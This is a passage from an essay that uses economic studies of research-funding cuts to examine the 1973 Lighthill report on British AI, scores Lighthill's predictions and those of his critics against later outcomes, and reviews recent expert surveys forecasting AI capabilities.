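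Unlike the cuts that followed the ALPAC report, these were followed by a recovery in funding. Officials would have had little reason to restore a field's money within three years if they had decided it was exhausted. Babina and colleagues say agencies often made such cuts because of unexpected shortfalls, sometimes after Congress had earmarked money for something unrelated. They found no sign that the programmes were declining beforehand. They also found no immediate change in patents or start-ups among companies in the same technical areas, which depended much less on federal money. A decline in the science itself should have affected those companies too.

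| Outcome for researchers whose programme lost money | Change |
|---|---|
| Federal research funding | down 28% |
| Private research funding, in fields that receive any | up 29% |
| Total research funding | down 14% |
| Publications | down about 15% |
| Chance of working at a university | down about 30% |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company | down about 80% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | roughly doubled |

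The lost papers were mostly the more basic and more frequently cited ones. The extra patents tended to be weaker, and companies owned more of them. Babina and colleagues attribute this to contract terms. A federal grant usually leaves researchers free to publish or start a company, while a corporate sponsor often claims the inventions. The publication figure is the least certain result, because the yearly estimates are noisy and the data cover only biomedical papers.

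The most useful finding for a historian of British AI is that the affected researchers' own federal funding stayed lower for years, even though programme budgets recovered. Students had moved to other projects, and teams had looked for money elsewhere. The harm fell on people who had no recent grant when the cut came, so two equally good researchers could fare very differently because one had applied a year earlier.

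### Moving scientists, and ranking their grants

If a funder later reverses a cut, it has to attract scientists back. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how much that costs at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH sometimes sets money aside for a particular topic and invites applications. Myers compared each topic with scientists' earlier publications and checked who applied. Both the money on offer and the topic's distance from a scientist's previous work varied, so he could estimate how each affected scientists' decisions to apply.

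Scientists' similarity to a topic mattered far more than money in whether they applied. The effect on applying was roughly 100 times larger for scientists in the top one per cent for similarity than for those at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version, in which Myers reported that getting a scientist to change direction by one standard deviation, a qualitatively small move, took four times the usual funds, or about $1 million more a year. In the published version, he adds that targeted money may still be worth it because it may attract more productive scientists.

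Those scientists could refuse and carry on as before, but people who lose their funding often cannot. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) compares American scientists affected by U.S.-China tensions with a control group. The affected scientists lost federal funding and were significantly more likely to leave their usual topics. A cut can therefore drive scientists away from their topics quite easily, while bringing them back with funding is expensive.

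In 2025, Azoulay, Clancy, Li and Sampat examined the common argument that a smaller budget would remove only the weakest projects. NIH reviewers score applications, so the economists could identify the lowest-priority 40 per cent of grants from 1980 to 2007. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they treated these as the grants a smaller NIH would not have made. They then searched the patents of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 for links to research those grants had funded.

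The share of drugs linked to the low-priority grants depends heavily on what counts as a link. According to MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines*, 51.4 per cent of the drugs had a patent citing at least one publication from those grants. For 11.7 per cent, at least a quarter of the citations were to such research. Only 14 drugs, or 2.5 per cent, had patents that directly acknowledged one of the grants. The economists say that a citation does not prove a drug needed the research. Another funder might have paid for the same work, or a company might have found another route.

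Even the cautious figures suggest that reviewers cannot reliably tell in advance which projects will prove useful. But the calculation concerns a hypothetical cut, so it cannot show how laboratories would have adapted. It also does not show that more funding always leads to more medical progress. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, describes the effects of doubling the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003 as mixed.

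### The American cuts of 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half, but Congress approved $8.75 billion, down from roughly $9 billion the year before, according to *Automation Without Understanding* (2026). Congress also rejected a proposed 40 per cent cut to the NIH and gave it a small increase.

New researchers fared worse than those budgets suggest. In the 2025 financial year the NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20 per cent fewer new grants, and the share of applications it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent (*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 2026). In *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*, a Chinese news report drawing on *Nature*, Wen Lele (2026) gave a forecast of about 6,100 new awards for 2026, which would be 46 per cent below the 2021 to 2024 average and the fewest since the early 1980s.

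Part of this drop comes from a change in how the NSF pays grants. For example, a funder with $10 million a year might award ten five-year grants annually, each worth $1 million and paid in yearly instalments of $200,000. Each year, $8 million would go to the 40 older grants and $2 million to the ten new ones. If the funder started paying new grants in full upfront, that $2 million would cover only two. The number of new awards would recover as the old grants ran out, but someone finishing a PhD in the meantime would have a much smaller chance of getting a first grant. Total spending would stay the same throughout, which is a good reason not to judge the British winter by the SRC's total spending alone.

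According to Wen, the NSF also moved $1 billion into a central account, and an anonymous employee said most of it was for a programme supporting fields such as advanced materials and AI. AI may therefore gain from a change that leaves less money for other subjects. In the NSF's social and behavioural sciences division, the number of new awards was about 11 per cent of the usual level, and these were largely in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making.

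Cuts also affected computing more broadly. The NSF spent about $1 billion on computing in 2024, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026). In 2025 the agency abruptly withdrew two grants from GenderMag, a project that helps developers find gender bias in software. Its co-director, Margaret Burnett, said in an interview that other sources of money also disappeared and that some researchers changed direction to keep supporting students. GenderMag is one project that was targeted for political reasons, so its case is weak evidence of how often computer scientists had to change direction.

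The American professional society for medical physics found that its members' NIH funding was similar in 2024 and 2025 but that its make-up had changed dramatically. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* (2026) adds, from experience of applying for and reviewing grants, that panels for methods, computation and instruments had tightened most. Lighthill's category B was research of that general kind. However, this observation comes from people who need the funding, and they did not measure it across the NIH.

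*Science under Threat?* (2026) compares economists in the United States with those in other countries and finds less American research on politically exposed topics after the threats to funding in 2025. Total output did not rise, so research on these topics fell in absolute terms. Some authors may only have avoided the topics' usual vocabulary, much as Michie thought British researchers did when they applied for AI money under other names. For most fields it is too early to tell how cuts have affected output, because in Babina and colleagues' data publications began to fall only in the second or third year after a cut. For a grant lost in 2025, that means 2027 or 2028.

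### Small fields with one main funder

The researchers Babina and colleagues studied got about 80 per cent of their money from the federal government, but through hundreds of separate programmes, so a scientist who lost funding from one could apply to another. British AI researchers in 1973 had only the SRC, a little medical research money and a few contracts, so losing the main source would probably have had a larger effect on them than the 14 per cent average. The study's finding on lost university careers should also apply to Britain for the same reason, and Hinton's failure to find a post there fits that finding. Permanent staff were better protected because the universities paid them.

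The growth in private funding and patents would probably not have occurred in early AI, because it occurred only in fields that companies already supported. When the US government cut DARPA's budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, it could cite rising corporate funding as one justification. Early AI had no comparable corporate support. IBM had helped to launch the field in the 1950s, but the National Research Council records that an internal IBM report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for it. Companies may give up on a young field at the same time as the government, and for the same reasons.

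Myers's estimate of $1 million a year applies to established medical laboratories. A young field can recruit more cheaply from neighbouring subjects, as Edinburgh did when it attracted a theoretical chemist and a psychologist. His finding about the cost of distance should still hold for rebuilding a team that knows a particular robot or program. The drug percentages depend on how patents cite research, so they shouldn't be carried over to AI, but a delay of decades between a grant and its use is plausible for any basic research.

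Averages are also less useful in smaller fields. A 15 per cent fall in publications across 1,300 people shows a general pattern, but in a field with one large department, a single resignation or a petition from the research fellows can matter more than the size of the cut.

These studies leave out the effect of a published verdict, the feature that most distinguishes the Lighthill and ALPAC cases. Babina and colleagues chose cuts that funders later reversed and that carried no judgement on the science. A verdict also reaches students choosing a subject and universities deciding whether to replace a professor, and it may keep influencing them after funding returns, as Hutchins's account of machine translation suggests. Testing this would require comparing many similar cuts, some with a damning report and some without, and two famous reports are too few for that.

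## Which predictions came true

People who checked Lighthill's predictions earlier disagreed about whether they had come true. Lighthill thought in 1986 that AI had developed much as he had forecast. In 1990 Lam judged that Lighthill had probably got more things right than wrong. Michie replied that the research between automation and brain science had not failed as Lighthill predicted. The three were judging different claims and had no common rule for scoring them.

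A fair way to judge both sides is to compare each claim, as the forecaster made it, with what had happened by any deadline he gave and by December 2026. Many of Lighthill's claims described AI as it stood and had no deadline. But the forecast in the symposium by Lighthill and colleagues covers the 25 years from July 1972, so 25 years is a reasonable deadline for any undated claim, his or his opponents'. Lighthill thought speculation beyond 2000 too uncertain to guide decisions, so later events do not make his forecasts wrong, but they do matter in judging whether the research was worth paying for.

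### Lighthill's claims

The dates in brackets are 25 years after an undated claim.

| Claim, 1972 | Deadline | By the deadline | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting recognition "appears completely out of reach" | None (1997) | Wrong: banks had machines that read handwritten amounts | Wrong: phones read handwritten notes |
| Speech recognition works only with a very small vocabulary | None (1997) | Wrong, but only just: dictation software had recently gone on sale | Wrong |
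| Prospects are poor for translation programs versatile enough to sell | None (1997) | Partly wrong: companies sold them, but people had to correct the output | Wrong |
| Faster computers do little for theorem proving | None (1997) | Mostly right, with one famous exception | Wrong |
| Chess programs play like county club players, and learning does not suit them | "At present" | Right in 1972, but a program beat the world champion in 1997 | Programs that learn are far stronger than any person |
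| The 1970s are too early for programs that teach by composing new material in English | 1980 | Right | Programs do this routinely |
| No general system will learn and handle a large body of knowledge this century | 2000 | Right | Such systems are in everyday use |
| Programs succeed only with detailed human knowledge of one subject | None (1997) | Mostly right | Wrong as a general rule |
| AI will split up, and general robot building will lose prestige and money | 1997 | Half right | Mostly wrong |

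How well Lighthill's predictions did depends heavily on when they are judged. In 1990 Lam found the remark about handwriting "mainly true", apart from machines that verified signatures, and thought that postal codes might be the next exception. He considered the remark about speech still valid, because nobody was yet selling a system that recognised continuous speech. Lighthill would have done well if he had forecast only 20 years ahead, but several of his claims failed in the last fourteen months of his 25-year forecast.

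In June 1996 American banks began using a cheque reader that Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T had built around a neural network. It cut the handwritten amount up in many possible ways, scored each piece as a digit and chose the reading with the best total, so it did not have to decide in advance where one digit ended and the next began. The banks considered such a machine worth having if it could read half the cheques with no more than one error in a hundred, leaving the rest to clerks. The US Postal Service began reading handwritten addresses by machine at about the same time. These were narrow tasks, and no program in 1997 could have read a page of hurried notes, but their practical use shows that reading some handwriting was not completely out of reach.

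By 1976, Carnegie Mellon's HARPY could recognize speech using more than a tiny vocabulary. In June 1997, the American company Dragon Systems began selling software that took dictation at normal speaking speed, after the user had read aloud to it for a while.

Lam's doubts about speech, like Lighthill's, did not hold up in the long run. British Telecom and its Japanese counterpart NTT were predicting that two businessmen would one day talk by telephone in different languages while a machine translated. Lam thought this combined two very hard problems and that practical use was far away. Phones can now do it, though he was right about the timing, since it took roughly another quarter of a century.

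Lighthill had expected progress to come from researchers who studied one practical problem closely, but in speech and translation it came largely from data. A witness told Parliament's Science and Technology Committee that people had long thought neither task could be automated, because both were too complex for anyone to build into an algorithm. That changed when researchers had enormous collections of recordings and human-translated texts.

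Before then, translation programs had achieved modest success. Canada's weather service began using one called METEO in 1977. Weather bulletins have a small vocabulary and many stock phrases, and METEO passed any sentence it could not analyse to a human translator. This fits Lighthill's rule about narrow subjects. Systran, which the European Commission used for official documents, fits it less well. Lam found that its translations conveyed the meaning reasonably well but needed editing. It once translated "satellite channel" as "Manche de satellite", using the French name for the English Channel.

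Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, gave much the same reason as Lighthill for the difficulty of translation, using an example from Winograd. If councilmen refuse a group of women a permit to demonstrate because "they" fear violence, "they" means the councilmen, but if the reason is that "they" advocated revolution, it means the women. A French translator has to choose between *ils* and *elles*, and grammar alone does not show which is correct. Michie concluded that the program would need to know almost as much about social and political life as the person who wrote the sentence. Both men were right that translation requires such knowledge, but neither expected programs to pick up most of it from text, without people having to organise it for them.

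Lighthill's predictions about theorem proving were more accurate. He thought computers could help mathematicians by working through a long list of leftover cases, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one this way to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Lighthill was more doubtful about programs that search for a proof themselves.

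The famous exception came in October 1996, when William McCune's program at Argonne National Laboratory settled a question that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s. After a search of about eight days, the program proved that three particular equations are enough to define the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Lighthill had recommended studying how mathematicians prove theorems, but McCune's program used general rules for manipulating equations. Still, there was only one such success in 24 years, and few mathematicians were using these programs in 2000.

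Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, because somebody supplies the steps and the computer only has to verify them. In 2005 Georges Gonthier announced that a computer had fully checked a proof of the four-colour theorem. By 2026 AI systems were proving conjectures that had been open for decades, and proof checkers were confirming many of the results.

Lighthill's best forecast was that nobody would build a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge before 2000. Some respected scientists had told him the opposite, but nobody built one by then. He also suspected that ingenious software might never match the brain's ability to organise itself. That now looks wrong, since today's large systems organise most of their knowledge during training.

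Lighthill added that problem solving would be of little use without feelings and relationships, because a program without them could not tell which problems were the right ones. In his notes for the television debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation*, McCarthy answered that people could keep choosing the problems for the time being. People mostly still choose them, and the programs are useful without feelings or relationships.

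Lighthill's claim that success requires detailed human knowledge of one subject is harder to judge. It described most programs up to 1997 well, including the chess program that beat the world champion. But by 1989 a program had derived more than 30,000 rules from examples for an expert system at Siemens, and Michie thought nobody could have built that system by interviewing experts. More recently, AlphaZero learned without human games, but it had to train separately for each game. Language models can deal with almost any subject, but they learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Programs have therefore succeeded without specialising or without human examples, but it is less clear that a program can do without both.

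The split Lighthill predicted partly happened. Researchers in vision, speech, language and robotics drifted apart after 1972 and set up their own conferences and journals. But they did not divide into automation and brain science, and universities went on running AI departments. Michie observed in 1990 that new interdisciplinary centres were springing up almost daily. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used the same basic kind of neural network for text, images, speech and robot control, so these subjects have more in common now than in 1997.

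### His opponents' claims

| Claim | Deadline | By the deadline | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to Lighthill, 1972: an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge is possible in the 1980s | 1989 | Wrong | Nearly right: AI systems know more than any person, but people dispute whether they are all-purpose |
| Letters to Lighthill, 1972: machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence by 2000 | 2000 | Wrong, except in narrow tasks such as chess | Right for many intellectual tasks, but not for all |
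| McCarthy and Michie, 1968: a program will beat David Levy at chess | August 1978 | Wrong | Right since 1989 |
| McCarthy, 1974: master-level chess will need more than better search | None (1999) | Wrong by 1983 | Wrong, although the best programs now recognise patterns too |
| Michie, 1973: primitive systems with seven basic abilities are "not very far off" | None (1998) | Wrong | Mostly right for software, less so for robots |
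| Michie, 1973: automatic assembly and other uses of AI could bring considerable economic benefit | None (1998) | Partly right: factories used many robots, but few of them needed AI | Right |

The scientists who wrote to Lighthill described possibilities rather than making firm predictions, but their dates were still badly wrong. They were not typical, however. Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, almost all of them thought machines would take more than 20 years to reach adult human intelligence. Their answers were split roughly evenly among 20 years, 50 years and more than 50.

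*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) pointed out that almost three quarters of these predictions had not yet turned out wrong. The 50-year predictions have since failed too, because no system had reached that level by 2022, though they were much closer than the predictions in the letters. Michie's article gives few details of how the poll was done, so it may not represent the whole field. Still, he published it two months before the SRC printed Lighthill's survey, and anyone at the Council who read *Nature* could have seen that many AI researchers shared Lighthill's doubts about the date.

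### The chess bet

The best-defined forecast on either side was a bet. In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, attended an AI conference at Edinburgh. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), he beat McCarthy in a friendly game at a cocktail party, and McCarthy remarked that a program would be able to beat him within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that McCarthy was wrong, and Michie took half of McCarthy's side. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, Seymour Papert of MIT and Edward Kozdrowicki of the University of California joined in later, and the total more than doubled.

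Lighthill's acknowledgements list Levy, McCarthy and Michie, so he had read or heard from people on both sides of the chess bet. By 1974 McCarthy already accepted that he might lose. He wrote in his review of Lighthill's report that he would be disappointed if programs had not passed the level of an experienced amateur by 1978, but "not extremely surprised".

Until 1977 Levy thought no program was good enough to justify a formal match. He changed his mind when CHESS 4.5 began to do well, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. In August and September 1978 he played its successor, CHESS 4.7, in Toronto, where it ran on one of the most powerful computers of the day. He drew the first game, won the next two, lost the fourth, and won the match 3½ to 1½, according to Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence*. Michie, McCarthy and Papert paid promptly, but Kozdrowicki did not, and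 Levy complained about him by name in a computer chess newsletter.

Levy won a second bet in 1984 against a program called Cray Blitz, but in 1989 Deep Thought beat him four games to none. It took 21 years for a program to beat him, rather than the ten that McCarthy and Michie had expected. Still, the 1978 match had shown real progress. Lighthill had written in 1972 that chess masters easily beat the best programs, and six years later a program won a game against an international master in a serious match.

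McCarthy was also wrong about how chess programs would improve. In 1974 he thought faster searching would not be enough for master-level play. He expected that a program would also have to recognise "chess ideas", such as how a rook and an advanced pawn can work together, and apply them to the current position. In 1983 Belle, a machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon had built at Bell Laboratories with special circuits for searching, earned a master's rating largely by searching deeper.

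IBM's Deep Blue used the same approach when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, on 11 May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula designed mostly by people. Lighthill had correctly described this method, but he took its poor results in 1972 as a sign that it would not go much further.

Levy made a similar mistake about the chess ending of king, rook and pawn against king and rook, on which he was an expert. He said that computers would never play it properly. In 1975 he won a $100 bet against some American programmers, who had not even started work on it. In 1977 he bet the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, and he lost about a year later.

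A program can play such an ending perfectly by looking up each position in a table of results. A pawn can stand on only 48 squares, each of the other four pieces can stand on 64, and either side may be about to move. That gives at most 48 × 64⁴ × 2 positions, or about 1.6 billion, and many of those are illegal. To build the table, a program can start with the positions where the game is already decided and work backwards, storing the result of every position it reaches. The length of the winning lines does not matter, because the program looks up the answer instead of searching ahead. Levy had objected that these lines were too long when Thompson suggested a table of this kind.

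Levy knew far more about chess than the programmers, and he was right that their usual methods could not handle this ending, but he lost because someone used another method. Lighthill's claims about handwriting and speech were wrong for the same reason. He had judged the tasks by the programs he saw attempting them, and the programs that succeeded worked on different principles.

### Robots

Michie understood the difficulty of robotics unusually well, which makes his optimism about it harder to explain. He wrote in 1973 that robotics looked like the simplest kind of AI but was really the most complex. He argued that everyone is a grandmaster at walking about and putting things together, because everyone has practised for most of their waking life. People do not notice this skill, so they think the tasks are easy.

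He compared the Apollo guidance computer with a person going to the tobacconist's. The spacecraft's world was so regular that a few equations described it completely. The person might find the stairs blocked, the front door locked or the street wet, and nobody could write a separate instruction for everything that might go wrong.

Michie's "working model" of intelligence had to build an internal picture of its surroundings, use the picture to plan, look for the information the plan depended on, recover when a step failed, cope with messy surroundings, accept new goals, and learn from its record of success and failure. By 1973 researchers had programmed each of these seven abilities into some experimental system, and some systems had most of them. Michie knew that learning was the least well understood. He underestimated how long it would take to combine all seven, which nobody had convincingly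 done by 1998.

He also reported that planners thought a ten-year programme of AI research was necessary before a robot vehicle could explore Mars by itself. NASA's first Mars rover, Sojourner, began driving there in July 1997, the month Lighthill's 25 years ran out. It could avoid rocks, but NASA had designed it to do much less than Michie had in mind, and people on Earth told it where to go.

By 2026 software agents could do most of what Michie listed, provided the work was on a computer. Robots were still some way behind, although driverless taxis carried passengers in several cities, a task McCarthy had said would definitely need AI. Warehouse robots picked mixed goods out of bins, which is close to what Freddy did with its heap of wooden parts. But robots that could do most household chores were not yet an ordinary purchase, so Lighthill's view that the general-purpose robot was a mirage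 has held up better than most of his claims about software.

The notice for the television debate, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, described him as very pessimistic about using computers, "even the very largest", to give robots anything like human intelligence. This more sweeping view has held up less well, because much of the progress since about 2010 has come from using very large computers.

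### Diagnosis, forecast and decision

Lighthill's diagnosis of AI in 1972 was mostly right, and McCarthy and Sutherland accepted a good deal of it. Lighthill's main error was to treat the field's difficulties as reasons to expect little from general research, even though such research was one way to find out which difficulties would last. McCarthy erred in the opposite direction when he wrote that he did not see how to set a date after which the field should count as a disappointment if chess programs had not reached master level.

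Lighthill's forecast was much more accurate on the most general questions than on particular tasks. He was right that the twentieth century would not produce a general learning system, and the scientists who had written to him were wrong. He largely agreed on this with the computer scientists in the 1972 poll, who also expected a long wait. Presumably most of them wanted the research to continue, so he and they disagreed less about how long success would take than about what to do in the meantime.

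If a line of research costs £1 million and has one chance in ten of producing something worth £50 million in 25 years, a prediction that it will fail has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If a funder discounts future benefits by 5 per cent a year, £50 million in 25 years is worth about £14.8 million now. A tenth of that is almost £1.5 million, so the research is worth funding. If the benefit takes 50 years to arrive, it is worth only about £4.4 million now, and a tenth of that does not cover the cost, so the research is not worth funding even though its chance of success is the same. Lighthill's survey contains no estimate of what category B would cost or what success would be worth, so even a perfect forecast of its chances could not have settled whether to fund it.

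There is a respectable case that withholding the money was wise. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which owe little to the robots and hand-written programs of 1972. Lighthill put neural networks in category C, where he thought speculative theorists had a real role. These systems also needed computers and quantities of data that did not exist in the 1970s and that no grant to Edinburgh could have supplied. Freddy's job of picking jumbled parts off a table took more than 40 years to become ordinary commercial work, so the return on that research would have been slow. Britain could also still use discoveries that the Americans had paid for.

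The success of neural networks counts against Lighthill's predictions. He approved of neural networks as models of the brain, and thought some of the most significant work had stayed close to biological data. But the networks that read cheques and now write prose resemble the brain only loosely, and their builders did not have to explain how the brain works. Before such a network was good enough to sell, it imitated a human ability without doing a useful job, which was Lighthill's definition of a robot. A committee that followed his categories strictly could have rejected it as both weak biology and unproven automation.

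General methods have lasted too. Programs, including those that look for mathematical proofs, still use the search methods that researchers developed on games and puzzles.

Britain also needed people who could use what the Americans discovered. Michie wrote in 1990 that most of the AI scientists who lost their posts found new ones overseas, and that the most gifted tend to leave first because they can most easily find work elsewhere. He was hardly neutral, having lost his own project, but the shortage of trained staff when the Alvey money arrived supports him. Lighthill could not have identified this loss by comparing past achievements.

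These arguments support different decisions for different projects. Freddy was expensive and its practical benefits were decades away, so the SRC could reasonably have refused to keep paying for it. Research on general methods of reasoning was cheap, so it had a decent chance of paying for itself even if most of it failed, and it kept trained people in the country. Lighthill sorted research by purpose without considering cost, so his categories could not help the SRC distinguish cheap risky projects from expensive ones.

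## Expert pessimism in present forecasts of AI capability

Readers of Lighthill's report had to wait until the late 1990s to see whether his forecasts would hold. Recent forecasts are easier to check, because since 2016 researchers have collected thousands of them with dates and probabilities, and some of the dates have passed. Experts have mostly expected AI capabilities to arrive later than they did, much as Lighthill did with handwriting and speech. Their economic forecasts have been more accurate. Some of the best-known optimists have predicted advances too early.

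### A survey about scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted the 1984 debate on an "AI winter", published a panel's report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) has a chapter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means a system that can do any intellectual task a person can. The report drew on the work of 24 experienced researchers and a survey of 475 people. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 67 per cent of respondents worked in universities and 53 per cent in North America.

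In the best-known result, 76 per cent of respondents said that scaling up current AI approaches, by giving models more data and computing power, was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who contributed to the report, shared their doubts. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* quotes him on the "vast investments in scaling", which he thought had come without a comparable effort to understand the systems.

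Respondents who expected a new idea to produce AGI by 2030 would have answered "unlikely", as would those who thought AGI impossible, so the 76 per cent is not a forecast that AGI is far off.

It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checks his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of progress and lists four sources of that progress. Developers trained models on more text, trained them by trial and error on tasks, let them compute for longer on each answer, and built software that lets them work as agents. All four were still producing gains when he wrote. If the combination produced AGI, some of the 475 would call it scaling and others a new approach, so nobody could judge whether the 76 per cent were right.

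### What AI authors expected

Katja Grace, who wrote about Michie's 1972 poll, has led four much larger surveys. The autumn 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), drew replies from 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. One group of respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", based on what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and assuming that science continued without major disruption. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. The survey a year earlier had put the 50 per cent date at 2060.

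Another group estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which is nearly the same event. They gave it a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two groups' dates are so far apart. One possible reason is that this group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver.

The forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents named the year by which they would give machines a 50 per cent chance of doing every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others estimated the chance by fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, and their combined answers put the 50 per cent point 34 years away.

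To turn thousands of answers into one date, the researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps call for judgement. Suppose one researcher is certain that a milestone will be reached in 2030 and another is certain of 2100. Their averaged curve gives a 50 per cent chance that it will have been reached by any year in between. Adding a third researcher moves the 50 per cent date to 2030 or 2100, depending on which of the two they agree with. When people disagree this much, the headline year is a poor guide to what any of them believes.

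The answers about particular tasks are easier to check. In 2023 the respondents thought AI would need 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, and 27 years, until about 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In the next survey, in December 2024, the median forecast for solving such a problem was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proposed solution to one of the prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, Lighthill's own subject. One of its models had found the proof, and OpenAI used another to formalise and check it. By October AI systems had solved hundreds of other open problems.

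These surveys contain little evidence of the opposite error, because most of their dates are still in the future. Older surveys suggest that the average expert's date for human-level AI depends heavily on who replies. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes one that combined several groups and had a median of 2040, with the earliest dates from people at conferences on AGI. Grace's 2016 survey of machine learning authors gave 2061. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey with a 50 per cent date of 2060. A small group in that survey had also answered in 2016, and their date moved from 2062 to 2076. That change was not statistically significant, but it was in the wrong direction. The experts' average shifted sharply only after the public had begun using ChatGPT.

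### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a more rigorous test with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people who made accurate predictions in earlier contests, mainly about world politics. The participants answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and tried to persuade one another. By September 2025 the Institute could check the answers to 38 of the questions, including four on AI. The table, from the Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

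| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The observed score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The observed score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The observed score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

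About one in twelve events forecast at 8.6 per cent should happen, so one such event does not show that the forecast was wrong. Four surprises in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance. If the four outcomes had been independent, multiplying the probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, but better language models raised all the scores together. The forecasters made a single mistake, underestimating how fast those models would improve, and it affected every forecast.

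Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The two groups were therefore not pessimistic about technology in general, since they underestimated software but overestimated industries that have to build expensive plants.

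### The expert panel

In 2025 the Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same sort of people repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts in one round: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the experts gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published its proposed Navier–Stokes solution only about a year later.

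The panel also forecast slow progress in software. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of programming task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. In April and May 2026 the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a version of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

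Todd, a member of the panel, found larger errors. He had been more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but expected AI to score only 32 per cent by the end of 2026. AI scored 94 per cent by September. The panel's economic forecasts were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on national income or employment by now, and there has been none.

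Scoring forecasts before their deadlines, however, exaggerates the experts' pessimism. A forecast of 3.4 hours by December can be shown to be too low in May, but nobody can show that it was too high until December is over, so early scoring will find more pessimists than optimists in error. The tournament's benchmark scores are better evidence of the experts' pessimism because the forecasters had predicted scores for a date that had passed.

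The wording of the Institute's question also makes the panel's forecast hard to interpret. The Institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually say that each description fitted best. It reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23 per cent, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate, and expects a fifth of the others to call it rapid, would answer 20 per cent. That answer measures expected disagreement within the panel, and the chance of rapid progress might be close to zero.

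The panel's AGI question also depends on a vote. Respondents estimated the chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and when they would do so. To count as AGI, a commercially available AI system would have to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100, and the median date if they did was 2050.

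The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive eventually, though newspapers could easily report it as the year by which AGI is as likely as not. A forecaster who gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of ever arriving would reach 50 per cent overall at the date when the panel's forecast reaches 62.5 per cent (0.5 / 0.8). The panel's dates for 50 and 75 per cent were 2050 and 2065, which puts that date in the late 2050s.

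### The range of views in late 2026

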